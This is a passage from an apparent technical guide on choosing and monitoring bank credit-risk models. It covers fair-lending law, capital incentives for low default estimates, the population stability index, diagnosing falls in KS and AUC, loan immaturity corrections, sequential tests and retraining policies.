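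With a scorecard, the bank can compare an applicant's points for each fact with those of a typical approved borrower and report the largest shortfalls. Boosted trees have no points, so the bank has to estimate how much each fact contributed, and the estimate depends on which borrower it uses for comparison. For example, an applicant may differ from the average borrower mainly because of heavy card use, but fall below someone who was barely approved mainly because of a short credit record.

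During parallel scoring, the bank can test its explanations for why the challenger would decline an applicant. It changes the input cited as the reason to a value typical of approved borrowers, then scores the applicant again. If the PD barely changes, the explanation is probably wrong. In a random-assignment test, the reasons for a decline have to come from the model that made the decision, so the bank must finish this work before the challenger declines anyone.

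A bank may reasonably reject a slightly better model that it can't explain well, but it should first check whether the problem lies in the model or in the explanations. For instance, limiting the trees so that a higher income can never raise the PD often makes the reasons much easier to defend and reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Fair-lending law and less discriminatory alternatives

US law forbids lenders to treat applicants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Some laws also restrict disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms one group much more than others. A lender can defend such a rule by showing a legitimate business need for it. The rule may still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need about as well.

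This matters when a bank has many candidate models. Suppose two challengers have AUCs of 0.752 and 0.750. Black applicants' approval rate is 72 percent of white applicants' under the first and 85 percent under the second. Where disparate-impact law applies, the bank would have difficulty justifying the first model by its 0.002 advantage in AUC.

In 2026, the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B through its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability. It had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC had removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

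Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis after the change, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so a bank could need to look for a less discriminatory mortgage model but have no such federal duty for its credit cards. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

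The federal rule is also being challenged in court. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of it, including the end of disparate-impact liability, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second suit against the rule, according to the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later rejects the rule, but it doesn't protect them from claims under state law.

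A bank that lends in several states therefore still has good reason to compare approval rates by group for each serious candidate. The swap set is useful for this because it contains everyone whose decision would change. Lenders collect applicants' race and sex for mortgages, but for most other consumer loans they generally can't and have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which makes small differences hard to measure. The bank should involve lawyers before using these results to choose a model, since picking one because of applicants' race could itself be illegal.

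### Why a bank may prefer the lower estimate

A challenger that predicts fewer defaults can make a bank look healthier without any change in borrowers' behavior. Lower PDs reduce reserves, which raises current profits. If the bank uses its own models to calculate capital requirements, lower PDs also reduce the capital it must hold. Under the international Basel II formula, a corporate loan with typical terms has a risk weight of about 115 percent at a PD of 2 percent, and 92 percent at a PD of 1 percent. With a capital requirement of 8 percent of weighted assets, the bank must hold about $92 million against $1 billion of such loans at the higher PD and $74 million at the lower.

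*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examines whether US banks respond to this incentive. It uses syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank reports its own risk estimate to regulators, so differences between estimates can't be due to one bank having a riskier borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the same bank reported lower risk at times when it had less capital. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves more capital or is harder to question. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information.

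An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that average PDs for a portfolio differed between banks by up to one percentage point, the same gap as in the Basel example.

German banks began moving their loans to model-based capital rules in 2007, one portfolio at a time. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared loans under the new rules with loans still under fixed risk weights, including loans to the same firm. They found that the banks' PDs under the new rules were too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in an early version of the paper. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often but had lower risk weights. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it.

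Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, so a low estimate could sometimes have been the right one. The German study compared estimates with later defaults instead. Together, the two studies make a strong case that capital rules influence reported risk.

Neither study observed a bank choosing between a champion and a challenger. A low PD could have come from the choice of model, the data behind it, a manual adjustment or a loan officer's judgment. The studies' averages can't show that a particular bank chose a particular model to save capital. Both studies are about loans to companies. Capital rules also give little incentive to lower PDs at the many US banks that use fixed risk weights.

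A bank can also end up with PDs that are too low without any dishonesty, because the lowest of many estimates is probably too low by chance, just as the highest of many AUCs is probably too high. If 20 models forecast the portfolio's default rate correctly on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the lowest forecast will be about 0.19 points too low on average. The committee should therefore see a challenger's calibration results alongside its effect on reserves and capital, and ask for stronger evidence when it lowers both.

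### What the approval record should contain

In SR 26-2, supervisors no longer ask managers to document why they selected a model, but a record of the reasons is still useful to the bank. If defaults exceed the forecast two years later, the people who chose the model may have left, and someone else can use the record to judge whether the decision was sound given what the bank knew at the time.

| Entry | What the hypothetical bank might record |
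|---|---|
| Permitted use | Three-year personal loans, but not credit cards or small-business loans |
| Selection rule | Lower losses per applicant, with the required margin and the date managers set it |
| Candidates | All 20 models, including those the developers dropped |
| Past-loan tests | Loan dates, number of defaults and results for every period, including those the champion won |
| Live test | Share of applicants, planned end date, size of the swap set and every early look at the results |
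| Forecast | A 2.7 percent default rate at 75 percent approval, with a margin of error |
| Financial effects | Switching costs, and changes in reserves and capital |
| Applicants | Tests of the reasons for refusals, approval rates by group and any alternatives considered |
| Objections | What the validators disputed, how managers answered and who made the final decision |
| Conditions | Who can reverse the switch, how long the old champion stays ready and when the first review is due |

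Objections are an especially valuable part of the record, because a record without any may mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody provided effective challenge. If managers overrule a validator, the record should include the validator's reasons in the validator's own words, since a summary by the managers will tend to make the objection look weaker than it was.

The bank should keep the same record when it rejects a challenger. It needs these past comparisons to set a sensible margin for the next challenger, and the rejected model may become useful if the champion later deteriorates.

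## Monitoring the champion and deciding when to challenge it

After a bank puts a model into production, it learns in stages how well the model works. Within weeks it can see who is applying, within months who is missing early payments, and after a year or more who has defaulted. The earliest evidence is the easiest to collect but the least reliable for judging whether the champion still predicts default.

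### What the bank can check and when

The hypothetical bank's new scorecard makes its first decisions in July 2026. The bank can check those loans at three points:

| Date | What the bank can measure on the July 2026 loans |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | Applicants' data, scores, approval rate and overrides |
| End of January 2027 | Borrowers who fell 30 days behind in the first six months |
| End of July 2027 | Defaults within 12 months, and so calibration, AUC and KS |

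The August checks mostly catch faults in the data, such as a supplier sending monthly income in the annual income field. They also show whether the bank is attracting different applicants.

In January the bank can compare early delinquency among July's borrowers with that of older vintages at the same age. It should compare borrowers with similar scores. If 6 percent of borrowers in a score band usually fall 30 days behind by month six, and 9 percent of July's borrowers in that band do, a change in the mix of scores can't explain the increase. The bank still doesn't know how many of July's borrowers will default.

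### The population stability index

The usual measure of change in scores or inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides borrowers into bands and compares each band's current share, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
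| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI's name and these thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) points out that banks use the thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

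Both error rates depend on the number of borrowers. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, the average PSI for B bands and n current borrowers is about (B − 1) / n. With ten bands and 100 borrowers, the average is 0.09, and the PSI would exceed 0.10 by chance about a third of the time. For the hypothetical bank's 2,500 loans a month, the average is about 0.004.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured these false alarms on census income data. For 30 simulated days, Singh drew random batches from the reference data, so any alarm was false, and set the PSI limit at 0.2. With 100 people a day, the PSI raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days on average. With 200 people it did so on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none.

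Very large portfolios have the opposite problem. At a bank with a million borrowers, the shift in the table puts 100,000 more of them in the high-risk band, but the PSI stays below 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues propose using a chi-square statistic instead. The bank decides how far a band's share may move before it matters, such as 5 percentage points, and the statistic's limit depends on that tolerance and the number of borrowers.

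### Why the PSI can't show whether a model works

Suppose the low-, medium- and high-risk bands in the table have default rates of 2, 4 and 10 percent. The shift towards riskier borrowers raises the overall default rate from 4.2 to 5.0 percent, as the scorecard predicts, so the model is still accurate, though the bank needs larger reserves. If instead the shares stay the same but the default rate in every band doubles, the PSI is zero even though the bank has twice the defaults it expected.

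The PSI also misses anything the scorecard doesn't measure. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a collections scorecard that may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates are already making it harder for borrowers to pay.

A high PSI for one input may matter little if that input has a small weight in the model, and the new borrowers may even be easier to predict. *CredWise* (2026) compares LendingClub's loans from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016. For borrowers' use of their revolving credit limits, the PSI rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, well above the customary limit for action. For annual income, it was 0.01 in both years. *CredWise* treats these values as signs of change in the inputs and doesn't conclude from them that the model had deteriorated. In the Brazilian study of small-business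 loans, PSI limits barely improved the choice between models.

### Four reasons for a lower KS or AUC

When the defaults are known and the champion's KS or AUC has fallen, the bank should first check whether chance could explain the drop. If 3 percent of a month's 2,500 borrowers default, the bank has only 75 defaults, and an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.033. Monthly AUCs from 0.69 to 0.81 would then be within normal sampling variation.

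The mix of borrowers may also have shifted toward groups that are harder to rank. A stricter cutoff lowers the champion's AUC through truncation bias, even if the model is as good as before.

The link between the inputs and default may have changed. For instance, ten years in the same job is a weaker sign that a borrower will repay when large employers start closing plants. This cause most clearly calls for a new model.

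Lastly, some of the loans may be too young. A borrower who will default next spring still counts as good today.

### Wang's method for explaining a fall in KS

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, suggests ruling out causes in a fixed order. Wang is a model validator at Citigroup, writing in a personal capacity. The bank stops as soon as the unexplained part of the fall is within its limit:

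1. Resample the old and current borrowers many times to get a 95 percent interval for the percentage change in KS. Continue only if the whole interval is worse than the limit, such as a fall of 20 percent.
2. Leave out products and sales channels that existed in only one of the periods. Then reweight the old borrowers so that each remaining product has the same share as it does now.
3. Reweight the old borrowers again, so that their incomes, card use and other inputs resemble those of current borrowers.
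4. Treat any remaining fall as a problem with the model.

In one simulation for step 2, the product whose borrowers were easier to rank shrank from 70 to 30 percent of loans, and KS fell from 59.8 to 45.8. Old borrowers with that product get a weight of 30/70, or 0.43, and those with the other product get 70/30, or 2.33. After this adjustment, KS was only 1.5 percent lower than before, so the change in product mix explained nearly all the fall.

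For step 3, the bank trains a second model to tell old borrowers from current ones and gives more weight to old borrowers who look current. Wang tested this on two simulated portfolios:

| Cause that Wang built in | Old KS | Current KS | Old KS after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk group grows from 35 to 75 percent of borrowers | 51.3 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| The model separates good and bad borrowers less well | 74.6 | 27.3 | 75.4 |

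In the first portfolio, the model would have performed just as badly in the old period with today's borrowers. In the second, it would have performed well with them, so the change in borrowers can't explain the fall in performance.

These simulations have clearer causes than most real portfolios. In the second one, Wang gave the old and current borrowers identical inputs, so the model meant to tell them apart should have had an AUC near 0.5, but its AUC was 0.644. The model may have fitted chance patterns, and a bank should test it on borrowers not used to fit it.

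A fall in KS can be a problem even when the mix of borrowers explains it. In the first simulated portfolio, the bank is lending with a model whose KS is 21.5, and a challenger might rank the new borrowers much better. The same applies to a new product, which Wang recommends monitoring separately. The Federal Reserve and OCC warn that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and using a scorecard on borrowers it wasn't built for can be misuse.

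Wang's steps don't include checking whether the loans are old enough. The bank has to do that first, by counting defaults over the same length of time for borrowers in both periods.

### Loans too young to have defaulted

Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, define a vintage's maturity as the share of its eventual defaults that have already happened. A bank can estimate this from older vintages and use it to correct the default rate:

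estimated final default rate = defaults so far / (number of loans × maturity)

Suppose that in the hypothetical bank's older vintages, 35 percent of the defaults in the 12-month window happened by month eight. A vintage of 2,500 loans now has 35 defaults at month eight, or 1.4 percent. The corrected estimate of its 12-month default rate is 35 / (2,500 × 0.35), or 4 percent, which is above the forecast of 3 percent even though the raw rate is well below it. With so few defaults, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.7 to 5.3 percent, so the forecast could still be right. If the next two vintages have the same result at the same age, the interval for all three narrows to 3.2 to 4.8 percent, and the bank has good reason to think the forecast is too low.

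Yin and colleagues tested corrections like this on Freddie Mac mortgages, using 200,000 loans for each year from 1999 to 2019. They trained models on only the outcomes known at a past date, predicted the seven-year default rates of the six youngest vintages, and compared the predictions with the actual rates.

| Outcomes used for training | Typical error, 2006 to 2012 | Typical error, 2013 to 2018 |
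|---|---|---|
| Defaults so far, with all other loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only vintages at least seven years old | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults so far, corrected for maturity | 49% | 26% |

Using only mature loans was the worst choice because those loans came from before the housing crisis or, later, from the middle of it. The hypothetical bank also leaves out immature loans, but its 12-month window excludes one year of data instead of seven.

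The correction also worked on 1.4 million loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, in a test that the researchers had registered before they downloaded the data. It cut the error in predicted default rates by 73 percent.

Immaturity can also cause errors in automated rules that drop older loans from the data when recent ones look different. Since young loans always have fewer defaults, these rules can end up keeping only the youngest vintage, and Yin and colleagues proved that this becomes more certain as the data grow. On the mortgages, the error of one such rule rose to 90 percent, compared with 50 percent with the maturity correction.

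The correction assumes that new loans default at the same speed as old ones. In one of the researchers' examples, a vintage defaults 30 percent faster than usual but will have 10 percent fewer defaults after seven years. At two years, the correction predicts 7 percent more defaults than usual, so the bank would conclude that the loans are worse when they are better. Estimating the vintage's own speed doesn't help much. In a similar example, the bank would need 58 times as much data to match the precision it would have if it already knew the speed.

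Loan immaturity distorts default rates much more than it distorts the AUC. Suppose half of the eventual defaulters have not yet defaulted, and the timing of default is unrelated to the score. The observed default rate is then half the eventual rate. But if 4 percent of borrowers will eventually default, a true AUC of 0.75 falls only to 0.745, because those who have yet to default are a tiny share of the borrowers counted as good. If 20 percent will default, it falls to 0.722. Young loans therefore rarely explain a large fall in AUC at a bank with a low default rate, although having fewer observed defaults also makes the AUC noisier.

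### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

Suppose the bank tests its champion every month at the 5 percent significance level, each time on a new vintage. If nothing is wrong with the model, the bank has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 84 percent chance in three years. If it tests ten unrelated measures, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

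With a Bonferroni correction for 36 months, each test would have to be significant at the 0.14 percent level. But the correction only works if the bank knows when monitoring will end, and champions often stay in use longer than planned.

Some tests remain valid whenever the bank chooses to look or stop. They work rather like a bet against the model. The bank starts with a stake of 1 and each month multiplies it by

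(chance of this month's result if the model has failed) / (chance of this month's result if the model is sound)

If the model is sound, the bank's stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however long the bank keeps betting.

For example, the bank might test a forecast default rate of 3 percent against an alternative of 4 percent. With 2,500 loans and 90 defaults, the factor is

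(0.04 / 0.03)^90 × (0.96 / 0.97)^2,410 = 2.5

The bank expected 75 defaults a month, and a single month with 90 isn't significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level. But after four such months in a row, the stake is 39, which is high enough to trigger an alarm. The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, so a recession can trigger the alarm even if the 3 percent forecast was reasonable for a normal year.

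This protection makes the test slower than one planned for a single date. Good months also shrink the stake, in this example to 0.03 after one month with exactly 75 defaults, so a model that worked well for two years and then failed might not trigger an alarm for a long time. The bank can address this by starting a new bet every month and combining the bets, but it then gets a weaker guarantee, on the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

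### A test on Freddie Mac prepayments

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) used tests of this kind to monitor models of mortgage prepayment, where a borrower pays off a loan early, often to refinance, but it didn't cover default. Prepayments are easier to monitor than defaults because the bank learns of each one in the month it happens. With a 12-month default window, the same tests would start a year late.

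Xu separated two kinds of change with the formula

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

The level, a, moves when every borrower becomes more or less likely to prepay than the model predicts. The slope, b, falls when the model's scores become less closely tied to who prepays. When mortgage rates fall, many more people refinance and the level jumps, but the slope may not change. Xu therefore tested the slope using only which loans prepaid in a month, taking the number of prepayments as given, so that a shock that raises everyone's odds equally has no effect on the test.

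The data came from 1.3 million loans. Xu compared a boosted-tree model that was frozen in 2015 with one retrained every January, and held back January 2016 to August 2025 until the analysis was settled. In those 116 months:

- The level test raised an alarm in January 2018 for both models. It was above its threshold in 70 months for the frozen model and 69 for the retrained one.
- Neither model's slope fell far enough to trigger the main slope test.
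- A more sensitive test, which looks for any change in slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained model in August 2019.

The main problem was the level, and yearly retraining did almost nothing to prevent it. The sensitive test has the weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, so a single signal in nearly ten years could be a false alarm.

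Xu also simulated monthly AUC with a constant slope, using the real loans and the real number of prepayments each month. The simulations reproduced about 70 percent of the variance in the retrained model's AUC during the held-out period, with a wide 95 percent interval of 48 to 100 percent. Most of the variation in a monthly AUC chart may therefore come from chance and changes in the portfolio.

### Matching the response to the finding

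| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The fall could be chance, or the loans are too young | Leave the model alone and test again with more outcomes |
| The mix of borrowers has changed, but PDs still match defaults in each band | Leave the model alone, and review the cutoff, prices and reserves |
| The ranking holds, but PDs are too low or too high throughout | Recalibrate |
| A sudden local problem has no outcomes yet, such as a factory closure | Add an overlay with an end date |
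| The model ranks similar borrowers less well than before | Rebuild, and test the new model against the old one |
| The cause is unclear, or a promising alternative exists | Open a contest with challengers |

Recalibration changes the PDs but keeps the ranking of borrowers. If the average PD is 3 percent and 4 percent of borrowers default, the bank can multiply everyone's odds of default by about 1.35. A PD of 10 percent then becomes 13 percent. If the slope has changed too, the bank can also stretch or compress the PDs without changing the ranking. The bank still needs to check either change on later loans, but both are much cheaper than switching models.

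An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's output, such as adding 2 percentage points to PDs in one town. It is useful when managers know something that isn't yet in the data. An overlay with no end date can hide a failing model for years, because the adjusted forecasts look accurate.

Results from LendingClub loans show why a bank should try recalibrating a model before rebuilding it. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) fitted three kinds of model to loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The AUCs were slightly higher in 2016, but the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent, and predicted PDs missed actual default rates by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Recalibrating the models by shifting all the log-odds by one constant removed 64 to 93 percent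 of that error.

The researchers calculated the shift from the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made the loans. A lender would have had to use older defaults, and its correction would probably have worked less well. Immaturity may also explain part of the rise in defaults, this time by making recent vintages look worse than they are. The public data leave out loans that were still running, so they include a loan that defaulted in its first year but can omit one that the borrower is steadily repaying.

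Challenging the champion doesn't commit the bank to replacing it. In *When Monitoring Should Trigger Validation*, written for the software company MathWorks, Belfanti gives the example of a simulated mortgage portfolio. The champion used the borrower's credit score, the loan's age and the unemployment rate. In 2019 it failed a calibration test for the year as a whole, but its PDs were mostly too high and nothing else had gone wrong, so the failure justified only an investigation. By April 2020 several measures had worsened together. Unemployment had risen sharply without a matching rise in defaults, and the average PD was three to four times the observed default rate.

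Belfanti then built a challenger that used house prices instead of unemployment. It avoided the April 2020 error and had similar calibration results, but it had a lower AUC and tended to overestimate defaults. A bank in this position might reasonably keep the champion and limit how much the unemployment rate can change its PDs.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A bank can retrain its model every year or wait until monitoring shows a problem. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They fitted boosted trees to loans made before 2010, then followed each policy from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 5 units to retraining and 1 unit to recalibration. They measured volatility as the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change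 in calibration error.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update only after an alarm | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The alarm policy recalibrated the model only when the inputs had changed and performance was poor, and retrained it only after a larger change in the inputs. It retrained once and recalibrated twice. That should cost 7 units, so the published figure of 12 probably includes building the first model. On either figure, the policy achieved more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost or less.

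Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made results less steady. Rahman and Tabassum think the cause is their flexible recalibration method, which can overreact to one year's noise. A single shift in the log-odds would be less prone to this.

The comparison of volatility is weak. The 95 percent intervals overlap heavily, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the alarm policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The researchers also set the alarm thresholds using the same nine years on which they judged the policy, which a bank can't do in advance.

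The estimated gains from retraining are probably too high as well. The model for 2015 was trained on the final outcomes of loans made up to the end of 2014, but LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, so many of those outcomes would not yet have been known. The model that was never updated was trained only on LendingClub's first two and a half years of lending, so retraining may have helped partly by supplying more loans, not just newer ones.

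A bank can combine the two policies. It can retrain every year, which is fairly cheap, but treat each new version as a challenger and promote it only if it beats the champion on later loans. The bank then goes through the expensive steps, full validation and switching, only when there is a likely benefit. If monitoring raises an alarm, the bank can run the next comparison early.

### Keeping a challenger as a permanent benchmark

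A bank can also keep one challenger running indefinitely and score every applicant with both models. Within weeks it can see for which applicants the two models' PDs are diverging, but not which model is right. Once the default window has passed, it can compare the models' AUCs and calibration.

The bank has to decide whether to retrain the benchmark. If it freezes both models, a growing gap in AUC suggests that conditions have changed in a way that hurts the champion more than the benchmark. If it retrains the benchmark regularly, the gap also includes the effect of not retraining the champion on recent loans.

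Shoeibi and colleagues measured a gap of the second kind. They trained some models on 2013 loans and others on 2016 loans, then tested both on other loans from 2016. The newer models had AUCs 0.008 to 0.016 higher. Even this small lead may be due to their larger training set (234,000 loans, compared with 135,000) rather than a change in borrowers.

A small gap is weak evidence that nothing has changed. To find out what their test could detect, the researchers altered some of the 2016 outcomes. Changing 4.6 percent of them did not widen the gap enough to count as a detection, and changing 9.2 percent clearly did so only for random forests. A benchmark with the same inputs as the champion also lacks the same information. If borrowers start hiding debts that don't appear in those inputs, both models will get worse and the gap may stay at zero.

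A growing gap between the champion and the benchmark can also result from truncation bias. If the champion decides whom to approve, this bias usually favours the benchmark, and the effect grows when the bank tightens its cutoff. Banks often tighten lending in a downturn, so the champion may appear to be falling behind just when managers are most worried about it.

The bank can check for this by removing from last year's loans the borrowers it would decline under today's cutoff. If the benchmark's lead on the remaining loans is as large as this year's, the stricter cutoff is enough to explain why the lead grew.
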